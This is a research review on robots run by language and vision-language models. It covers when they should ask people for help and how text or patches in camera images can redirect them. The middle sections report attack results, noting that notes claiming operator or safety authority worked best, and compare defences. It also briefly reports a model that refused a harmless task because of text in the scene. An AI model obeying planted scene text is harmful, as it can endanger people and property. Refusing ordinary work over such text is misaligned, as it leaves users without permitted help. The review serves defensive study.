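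For example, with nine calibration situations and an accepted error rate of 20%, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the right options scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15, the cut-off is the eighth-highest score, 0.35. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, both are above the cut-off and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

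With an error rate of 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine numbers, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled situations, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. For the longer tasks, the program records the right option's lowest score at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

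In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when the robot always took its top option. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a set total, succeeded about as often but asked for help at 72% of the steps.

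In an office kitchen, a mobile robot had a target of ending up with the right plan 85% of the time. It did so 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because the arm couldn't always carry out the plan. It asked for help in 67% of cases. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained. With this model, the robot still met its target for plans but asked for help in 86% of cases.

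### Fewer questions, and questions about movement

Training the model with the cut-off in mind can reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) penalises a model whenever a wrong option passes the cut-off alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the robot asked a question on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It finished 49.8% of its missions without asking anything, up from 41.2%.

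Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object to KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system draws ten movement sequences from the control model and predicts the outcome of each. A VLM then compares descriptions of these outcomes, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several options pass the cut-off, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks the person to take over and show it the movement. When a real arm sorted cups into bins, people intervened for about 6% of the time, compared with 16% when the robot instead asked for help whenever several copies of the control model disagreed.

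The guarantee doesn't depend on the scores, but they still affect how often the robot asks for help. When Yuan and colleagues had the vision-language model reason step by step before scoring the options, its scores indicated ambiguity in almost every case, and some versions of the system asked a question nearly every time.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) applied conformal thresholds to the movements of a vision-language-action model (VLA), aiming to catch at least 80% of the steps at which the robot needed help. Such a guarantee does not limit false alarms. One threshold caught 82% of these steps, but only 32% of its alarms were justified. A small neural network that tracked how the VLA's uncertainty changed within each step caught 78%, and 80% of its alarms were justified.

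Another approach sets the threshold by how often whole tasks fail. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) reached their target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings. The targets were modest, between 35% and 80%, and an expert model made 21% to 49% of the decisions on average, depending on the vision-language-action model (VLA). The timing of the requests helped. With one VLA, success averaged 72.0%, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked equally often at random moments. The robot also stores the expert's corrections and reuses them, which changes its behaviour, so developers have to recalibrate the threshold after every update.

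### Where the guarantee stops

A conformal guarantee holds on average, not for each kind of order. A robot can be right 95% of the time overall by being right 98% of the time on nine tenths of its orders and 68% of the time on the rest. If that last tenth consists of orders involving medicines and cleaning products, the robot can meet its 95% guarantee and still get about a third of the orders that matter most wrong.

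The guarantee also treats all mistakes as equally serious. KnowNo's cut-off depends on ε but not on L, so the robot needs no more certainty to throw away the heirloom than the chipped mug. Developers could set a stricter ε for irreversible actions, with a separate calibration set. They could also require confirmation before every irreversible action, regardless of the model's confidence, but the robot would then have to recognise which actions are irreversible.

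The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the calibration set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings and different operators as reasons why the guarantee doesn't strictly hold once a robot is in use. But Wang and colleagues moved their planner to a grid with unfamiliar objects, such as fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating it, and it still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) helps explain why. It shows that, for its own method, the loss of coverage depends on how much the pattern of errors changes. A new room therefore matters little if the robot makes the same mistakes there, but the owner of a new home can't know in advance whether it will.

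Finally, the right action has to be among the candidates. KnowNo includes option E for cases where it isn't, so that a person can supply the missing action whenever E passes the cut-off. Without this option, the guarantee would fail whenever the model left out the right action. Even with it, the model has only the text description to work from. If the object detector misses the plastic bowl, putting the metal one in the microwave may be the only option left, and the robot won't ask. Ren and colleagues name this dependence on the description as a main limitation, along with the assumption that the chosen actions work.

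### The person who has to answer

KnowNo also assumes that the person answers faithfully. If the person approves everything, the robot is as likely to be wrong as it was before asking. In the formula (p − e) · L > c, e then equals p, so asking isn't worthwhile however small c is.

Most of the evidence on approval by habit comes from software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and some reports involved both problems. Such reports can't show how often approval prompts prevent damage, because people rarely report near misses.

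*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older findings that few people pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and that they tend to accept consent dialogs that look familiar. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure rather than trust. Fifty approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence that a robot can stop asking.

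Asking more questions can therefore make a robot less safe. In a hypothetical example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer who gets five requests a day reads each one, while a reviewer who gets 500 approves a harmful action somewhere after the three-hundredth. A household robot could easily put its user in the second reviewer's position. If it asked at 58% of its steps, like the arm that sorted toy food, it would ask 58 questions on a day with 100 steps. In the tests reported in *PACT* (2026), frequent questions did not reliably make a robot's help more accurate.

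One remedy is to save questions for actions that could do lasting damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones without asking, and sends everything else to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A household robot might fold towels without asking, ask before it throws anything away, and never put metal in a microwave. The gate doesn't need a reliable p, but it does need to sort actions correctly, which can be hard. Pulling a book out from under a lamp looks low-risk but could knock the lamp over.

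A robot that asks before acting may find nobody free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but many requests came at once, and delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then changed the software so that the cars would cross such junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported.

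The cars' uncertainty had a common cause, so they all needed help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 robots each ask one question every two hours and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Five people can keep up. If an event makes every robot ask once every six minutes, answering them takes more than 80 people. A robot therefore needs a safe way to wait when no answer comes. A robot holding a jar may only need to put it down, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks traffic.

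The robot's question should name the cleaning product or other object it is about to use and any damage it expects, because even an attentive person may not know about the hazard. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) considers cases where a person corrects a robot but is mistaken. With its method, the robot chooses between checking its surroundings and questioning the speaker before it relies on the correction. For instance, if someone insists that a pan is cold, a robot with a temperature sensor can measure it.

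The robot can also misunderstand a correct answer. Pathak and Krishna took replies that named the cause in the robot's own terms and replaced them with everyday wording, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". The share of cases in which the robot identified the right cause fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, but changed little for two others. One model took "it skidded out" to mean that the object had never been there.

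## How text in a camera image can redirect a robot

A robot can identify the source of an answer when it asks its owner a question, but it cannot identify who wrote the text its camera captures. A note on the green bin might come from the owner, the manufacturer or a visitor.

### One representation for images and orders

Vision-language models (VLMs) may follow such a note, whoever wrote it, because of how they process their inputs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model with a formula that, in simplified notation, is

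y = L(V(I), T(p))

Here I is the camera image and p is the prompt, which contains the person's order and any standing instructions from the developer. The vision encoder V turns the image into lists of numbers, and T does the same for the prompt. The language model L processes both sets of numbers together in one shared representation and produces the output y, such as the next step of a plan.

The shared representation makes the robot useful because it connects the words "green bin" in the order with the green bin in the picture. It also lets a word in the picture influence the plan in much the same way as the same word in the order. Developers can mark which part of a prompt comes from the user, but no such mark exists for a sentence inside a photograph. The model may well recognise that the sentence is on a sign, but the image doesn't show who put the sign there or whether that person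 has any right to direct the robot.

Text can also mislead a robot without giving it an order. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested a simulated household robot that recognises objects with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Earlier research had shown that a handwritten label can make CLIP mistake an object for whatever the label names. In the simulation, the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.28 separated them. But a label naming the object scored about as high as the object itself, so no threshold could separate the two.

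Misleading labels made the robot pick up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 tasks (67.8%). In 37 cases it took the label itself, and in three it took a knife standing in front of the label. The robot saved each recognised object in a map and never checked the entry again. In several runs it saw the label, explored for a few more seconds and then came back for it.

This robot was not typical, though. Its standard recognition software doesn't respond to text, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent robots that use models like it. Even without misleading labels, the robot could complete or nearly complete only those 59 tasks out of 1,199. Still, the experiment shows that refusing orders from strangers wouldn't be enough, because the robot was trying to carry out its owner's order when it picked up the wrong object.

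### Patches, jailbreaks and tampering

An adversarial patch is a pattern of pixels calculated to disrupt a neural network and, unlike the text in these attacks, people can't read it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested patches on simulated robots. One control model completed 95.5% of its tasks normally but only 32.5% with the most effective patch in view. It completed 62.25% with a patch of random pixels, so about half of the loss came from having an unfamiliar square in the scene. Random pixels had much less effect on a second model, which the researchers had not used to calculate the patch. Its success rate fell from 99% to 92.25% with the random patch and to 41.75% with one of the calculated ones.

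Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that patches also make physical robots fail more often. Most of this work aims to make the robot fail, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches meant to steer it towards an action the attacker chooses. Patches work differently from written text, but an attacker can sometimes achieve the same result with either.

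Burbano and colleagues tested patches on a model that chose a roof for a drone to land on. A patch covering 5.5% of the image made it choose the wrong roof in 10% of cases. One covering 64% did so in 40%, but a patch that large is hardly practical. They tested written signs on other models, so the results for patches and signs aren't directly comparable.

In a jailbreak, the person talking to the robot is the attacker and tries to get around its rules. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference in which conversation alone led a Unitree robot dog to attack a person. In visual prompt injection, the person giving the order usually wants something harmless, but a third party changes what the robot does with text in the camera image. Training a robot to refuse dangerous requests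 may help less in this case because the order itself isn't dangerous.

Tampering requires access to the robot's software, network or training data. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) mentions false commands sent over a robot's internal network and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours an attacker builds in during training. Passwords and software updates help against some of these attacks, but not against text on a piece of paper in the robot's view or someone who rearranges the objects in the room.

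### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by showing a vehicle's camera a sign with text on it. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. They know the task and the developer's standing instructions and can query the model the vehicle uses in advance, but they don't know exactly what the camera will see.

The tests covered three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded roof over the empty one. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM had to choose a car's next action, such as braking for pedestrians, and the attacker wanted a different action. In the third, a drone using a system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car, and the attacker wanted it to follow a civilian car instead.

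The researchers ran each task with two VLMs, GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5 8B. They also compared their method, CHAI, with the earlier SceneTAP, which designs text for a single known image. The table shows how often the model produced the output the attacker wanted. The last column covers images the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
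|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The "No sign" column shows how often a model makes the attacker's preferred mistake when there is no sign. InternVL did so in 29.4% of the driving cases, so the sign added only about 25 percentage points. On new driving images, where the rate without a sign was 33.1%, the sign added 18 points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its errors.

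Some of the paper's headline figures are higher than those in its tables. The introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but the results table has 92.0% and 92.5%. The introduction also puts average success on new images above 70%, but the six figures in the last column average 69%. These differences are small and don't change the conclusion. More importantly, the headline figure of at least 87% for a physical vehicle applies only to GPT-4o.

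In that experiment, a second vehicle blocked the path of a small robotic car, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o issued a command to proceed in 4.3% of cases. That rate rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the vehicle and 42.1% with one beside the path. These figures come from photographs the car's camera took in different positions and lighting, so they measure wrong commands rather than collisions.

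In one case, GPT-4o's explanation described the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still told the car to proceed because of the sign. In another test, it followed a misleading sign even though a real stop sign was in view.

The signs' effect depended largely on the meaning of their text. When the researchers kept the adjusted appearance of the tracking signs but substituted less suitable text, GPT-4o's error rate fell to zero. This is consistent with the model reading the sign rather than reacting to a pattern of pixels.

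Burbano and colleagues tested whether a moving vehicle, which sees a sign from many angles, could correct an early mistake. Their simulated drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign but landed on the debris in 92% of runs with a sign, so seeing the roof from changing heights and angles evidently didn't protect it.

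An attacker may not need to know what the robot's owner has asked for. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed printed text in front of a ground vehicle's camera without tailoring it to the user's command. Across six models, the success rate ranged from 80% to 98%. However, they counted an attack as successful whenever a chosen word appeared in the model's answer, so an answer that mentioned the word only to reject it would also count. The share of attacks that would change what a vehicle does may therefore be lower.

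### A note beside the baskets

Samarakoon and colleagues studied a more ordinary job, sorting plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, with fruit going in the blue one. A camera above the table photographed the scene, including a printed note below the baskets. From these pictures, a VLM had to choose which item the robot arm should pick up and where to put it. The arm didn't carry out the plans.

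The researchers used 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting. They combined these with three arrangements of the table, three versions of the order and three models, and repeated every combination ten times:

21 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 5,670 trials

An attack counted as successful only if the model chose the item and basket the note was meant to make it choose. This happened in 27.0% of the attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never had this effect, so the presence of text alone wasn't the cause.

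The notes were of four kinds, with five of each. Averaged over the three versions of the order, their success rates were:

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles an ordinary label | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Replaces the sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claims authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradicts the order | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |

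Text that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked far better than anything else, so the overall rates of 27.0% and 29.4% depend heavily on the mix of notes. An attacker who had read the results could choose the most successful note, which worked in 80% of trials on average across the three models. But some of the effective notes looked like safety notices, which a robot should take seriously when they are real.

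The results are closer to 60 separate observations per model (20 notes with three orders) than to 1,800, because the ten repetitions mostly seem to have given the same result and the arrangement of the table made little difference. With the five authority notes, for example, the success rate with GPT-4o was exactly 80.0% for two of the three orders, which suggests that four notes worked every time and one never did. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

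### When a clearer order made things worse

One version of the order named only the destination, a second named both the fruit and the destination, and a third spelled out the whole sorting rule. The third had the highest attack success rate with all three models, at 31.8% for GPT-4o, 41.2% for Gemini and 7.0% for Qwen, even though one might expect the most detailed order to be the hardest to override.

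Notes that replaced the sorting rule explain part of this. They never worked with the first two orders, but when the order stated a rule, they worked in 20% of trials with GPT-4o, 38% with Gemini and 6% with Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an order stating a rule gives the note a rule to replace. A specific order, such as putting a banana in the blue basket, leaves less to reinterpret.

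The overall effect is clear only for Gemini, whose rate rose by 15.5 percentage points between the second and third orders. GPT-4o's rose by only 1.8 points, because the rule also made it less likely to follow notes that directly contradicted the order. The researchers tested only one wording of each kind of order, so the difference might come from something else in the third order, such as its length. These results don't yet justify advising owners against giving robots explicit rules.

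### Mentioning a note and obeying it

Besides a plan, each model had to give a short explanation. Samarakoon and colleagues searched the explanations for references to the note and found one in 99.9% of successful attacks. The success rate is therefore almost exactly

P(success) = P(mention) × P(success | mention)

where the second factor is the share of trials with a mention in which the model did what the note said.

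| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Attacks succeeded at similar rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the note more often, while GPT-4o was more likely to comply once it had mentioned it. Attacks succeeded about 5.4 times as often against GPT-4o as against Qwen, mostly because Qwen was less likely to comply with the notes it mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned notes 1.45 times as often as Qwen, and its compliance rate for those notes was 3.7 times as high. If Qwen had mentioned notes as often as GPT-4o but kept its own compliance rate, attacks would have succeeded in about 7% of trials. If it had kept its own mention rate but complied as often as GPT-4o, they would have succeeded in nearly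 19%.

The evidence doesn't justify using mentions of a note to measure how much attention a model pays to text in the scene, as Samarakoon and colleagues do. The model had to give the item and basket before its explanation, so the explanation may only justify a choice already made. A model could also read a note, disregard it and not mention it. When attacks failed, GPT-4o explicitly rejected the note in only 11.2% of cases, and the other 88.8% could include both notes it missed and notes it silently ignored.

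The breakdown is still useful to developers because a robot that misses most notes may look safe in a test but become less safe with a better camera. Such changes should matter less for a robot that notices the notes and doesn't obey them. Simple defences also greatly reduced the attacks' success rates in the study, though some would make it harder for a robot to read labels it needs.

### Newer and larger models

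GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models by late 2026. Some evidence on newer ones comes from smart glasses, which also give a VLM a moving camera's view of a room. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs taken through such glasses with printed text in view. At one metre, the text misled Qwen3-VL-235B in 66.7% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 40.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.9%. At two and a half metres, where the text was harder to read, the rates were 28.6%, 29.7% and 2.4%.

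The newer model was not always safer. When the user asked whether it was safe to walk towards some stairs, text in the image misled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 88.4% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the user asked for the way to an exit, the rate rose from 23.0% for the older model to 53.8% for the newer one. The percentages fit a sample of about 26 images per question, so a single image changes a rate by nearly four percentage points, but both gaps are much larger.

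Larger models were often more susceptible, perhaps because they read text better. Burbano and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their signs kept more of their effect on new images with GPT-4o than with InternVL. But a model can read text well without following it. Qwen3-VL-32B resisted 95% of the attacks in the sorting test, while Qwen3-VL-30B, a model of similar size from the same family, gave the wrong way to the exit in 96.1% of cases in the glasses test. A low attack success rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore misleading text in another setting, such as a kitchen.

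Tests of the most recent models in robots have so far provided little evidence about how text in camera images affects them. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that visual tricks affected even the most cautious of five systems in a test called RoboSpoof. In the headline example, a blurred spot on the camera led a robot to grab a knife. This suggests that current robots are still sensitive to manipulated images, but it doesn't show how they respond to written instructions.

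### From a wrong plan to a wrong movement

Most of these experiments end with a model's response to a single image, but a real robot's planner may choose a new step many times during one task. If a note had an independent 27% chance of changing each of ten decisions, it would change at least one in 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%, of tasks. The true share is probably lower, because a given note tends to work or fail consistently.

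Text can interfere with a robot without changing its plan. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a model reason longer than necessary, which delays the robot's reactions. Text can also make a robot refuse a harmless job, as a physical robot arm did in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) when an artwork containing words was nearby.

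It is less clear how vision-language-action models (VLAs) respond to instructions written in the scene. Many VLAs, including OpenVLA, use vision encoders that are known to respond to text, according to Iranmanesh and Liu. Yet *Encoded but Not in Control* cites earlier work in which VLAs kept doing the same thing after researchers corrupted their instructions. If a VLA is barely affected by its owner's instructions, text on a wall may also have little effect on it. That would make the VLA harder to redirect with text, but no better at its job. The visual attacks on VLAs described above all use pixel patches, so they don't show how VLAs respond to written instructions.

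There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone using a sign to redirect a working robot outside a laboratory or demonstration. This is only mildly reassuring, because few robots that run on general-purpose models are in use, and an owner who finds a watering can in the wrong bin may never suspect that the robot was following a note on a shelf.

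## Telling genuine warnings from misleading text

A robot that ignored all writing would be safe from a misleading note on a shelf, but it would also lay a coat on a bench marked "wet paint" and roll past a "do not enter" sign. Obeying all writing would prevent both mistakes, but then anyone could control the robot by writing instructions where it would see them.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* calls this problem trust-boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates inputs the program may treat as instructions, such as a user's commands, from data it may not. A camera image has no such boundary, yet a robot should sometimes follow a "do not enter" sign over its owner's instructions and should never follow an advertisement over them.

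The paper illustrates this with one instruction, "turn right", in three settings. At a roadblock, the sign directs cars around it, and a car that ignores the sign may crash. At a car park, the sign matters only to drivers who want to park. Near a cliff, someone has put the sign up to send the car over the edge. Ignoring the sign at the roadblock is a fail-closed error, and obeying it at the car park or the cliff is a fail-open error. Because the wording is the same each time, no list of trusted or banned phrases could separate the three cases.

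### Testing with both kinds of text

Earlier tests mostly rewarded models for rejecting any text in the scene, so a model that never read anything would have scored perfectly. The paper with the "turn right" example therefore tested helpful and misleading text together. In its robot tasks, a user might ask for a credit card to be put on a shelf. A helpful notice warned that the paint on the table was still wet, and a misleading one told the robot to throw the card away. In its image-editing tasks, a helpful notice might say that copyright forbids changes, and a misleading one might call for a different edit.

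The researchers ran 250 image-editing cases and 100 robot cases. In each case, the model wrote a plan, and they measured whether the plan was closer to the user's order or to the text in the image. The table shows how often seven models followed each kind of text, first on their own and then with the paper's proposed defence, which separates reading from deciding.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
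|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without a defence, most models ignored nearly all the text, whether it was helpful or not. GPT-5 never followed a misleading notice, but it followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. Failure to see the text doesn't explain this, because most of the models detected it more than 80% of the time when asked to look for it.

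These figures probably describe image editing rather than robots, because the accompanying accuracy rates are all multiples of 1/250 and there were 250 image-editing cases. The paper reports that misleading text had the most influence in the robot tasks, so the balance between the two errors may differ there. All seven models are old by late 2026.

### Separating reading from deciding

The proposed defence calls a VLM three times:

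1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image without acting on them.
2. The second call compares this list with the user's order and with safety rules for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading. A genuine prohibition counts as helpful, and text that tries to change the task counts as misleading.
3. The third call writes the plan. It follows the text if the label is "helpful" and the user's order if the label is "misleading".

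The two steps worked well only together. With only the reading step added, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases instead of 5.5%, and Claude in 29.1% instead of 11.5%. A likely reason is that copying a sign into the prompt gives it the same form as an order. With only the judging step added, both models followed almost no text, whether it was misleading or a genuine warning.

The paper sums up its result as more than 95% of helpful cues being kept, while misleading ones succeed about 3% of the time. The 95% figure holds for the four large commercial models but not for the three small ones, which a robot is more likely to run on board.

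The researchers also compared their system with existing defences. For written text, they used GPT-4o on image editing and presented the text in seven ways. Averaged over all seven, the results were:

| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 50.4% |
| Text-recognition software | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| A VLM that transcribes the text | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| A VLM that filters out every instruction or warning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
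| Reading and deciding separately | 2.2% | 93.3% |

The filter stopped every attack, but only by removing every warning, including genuine ones. The paper also tests the filter and two forms of image compression against pixel noise that people can't see, which brings its count of existing defences to six. Compression cut the success rate of misleading noise on a Qwen model from 85–94% to 3–8%. It also blocked "helpful" noise, which the paper counts as a loss, but this hardly matters because nobody posts a genuine warning as invisible noise. The proposed system still let through 34–56% of attacks that used misleading noise, so it would make sense to compress the image before reading it.

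An unprotected GPT-4o planner controlling a real robot arm put a toy rabbit in a box despite a handwritten note that its paint wasn't dry, while the protected version raised an alert. In edited street scenes, the unprotected model turned right because of a billboard and drove past a "road closed" sign, while the protected one responded correctly to both. These single examples show that the method can work outside a benchmark, but not how often it does.

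The design has weaknesses. If the text counts as helpful, the third call no longer includes the user's order, so a car that stops at a closed road no longer has its destination. A single label also doesn't suit a scene with one genuine sign and one false one. The same model both reads and judges the text, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, warn that a judge built on the planner's model may share its vulnerabilities. Three calls also take longer than one, which matters for a moving car.

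### What the smoothing guarantee covers

The paper also claims a mathematical guarantee against noise, based on randomised smoothing. This technique makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no sufficiently small change to the original image can overturn it. In the standard version with two possible answers, the guarantee holds for any change smaller than

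R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the added noise, p is the share of copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a change of √3 (about 1.73), more than five times R. A written sign covers thousands of pixels, so the guarantee is not useful for text on paper.

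The guarantee also doesn't cover the noise in the paper's tests, at least with these settings. That noise could change every value by up to 6%, which on an image of 224 by 224 pixels adds up to as much as 24. The tested system made only three model calls per decision, far fewer than smoothing normally needs, so the guarantee apparently applies to a version that the main tests didn't use. Smoothing also only makes an answer stable, so if the model already follows a false sign, smoothing can guarantee that it keeps doing so.

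### Three defences for a sorting robot

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler defences in their fruit-sorting task. The first was an instruction in the prompt to ignore any text in the scene. The second was a check in which the same model received the image, the order and the proposed plan in a fresh call and corrected the plan if it didn't follow the order. The third was masking, in which text-recognition software covered all the writing with a plain colour before the model saw the image. The table shows how often misleading notes still succeeded.

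| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction to ignore text nearly solved the problem for Gemini but not for GPT-4o. When the order spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that Gemini benefits more because it tends to reason openly about a note before rejecting it. Most of the failures that remained after the second check involved notes that claimed authority or cited safety.

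Masking reached zero because it hid the notes from the model. The result therefore depends entirely on the text-recognition software. That software did the same job whichever model or order came next, so the 5,400 trials with masking tested it on only 60 different photographs (20 notes in three arrangements of the table), all with a clearly printed note in the same place. Sixty successes in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%. Handwriting, odd angles and poor light would probably raise the miss rate.

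None of the three defences reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task required no reading because the baskets differed in colour and the fruit was recognisable by shape. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, and Samarakoon and colleagues name medicine, food packaging and warehouse shelves as cases where their defences could do harm. Masking would also hide genuine warnings such as "wet paint", and if a robot did stop for the sign, the second check would classify the stop as a failure to follow its order and correct it.

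A more selective filter might avoid some of this. In their smart-glasses study, Li and colleagues had a language model score how likely each piece of text was to be a disguised instruction, then blurred only the pieces that scored above 0.7. On average across 12 models, text misled the models about the way to an exit in 37% of cases without the filter and 3% with it. For questions about stair safety, the rate fell from 49% to 8%. But the filter could also blur genuine signs such as "do not enter", which are instructions too. Li and colleagues argue that selective blurring has little downside, but they don't measure how many genuine signs it removes.

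Filters can also miss text that an attacker has disguised. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) built a filter for robots. It stopped every known attack pattern but missed 58 of 570 disguised attempts (10.2%). It raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 14%.

Training offers another way out. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, asked models two kinds of question about the same photographs, some about objects and some about writing, with and without a misleading word added. They then trained one version of each model only on object questions and another on a mixture. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were typical:

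| Version | Objects, with misleading word | Writing, no misleading word | Writing, with misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Trained to ignore text | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Trained on both | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

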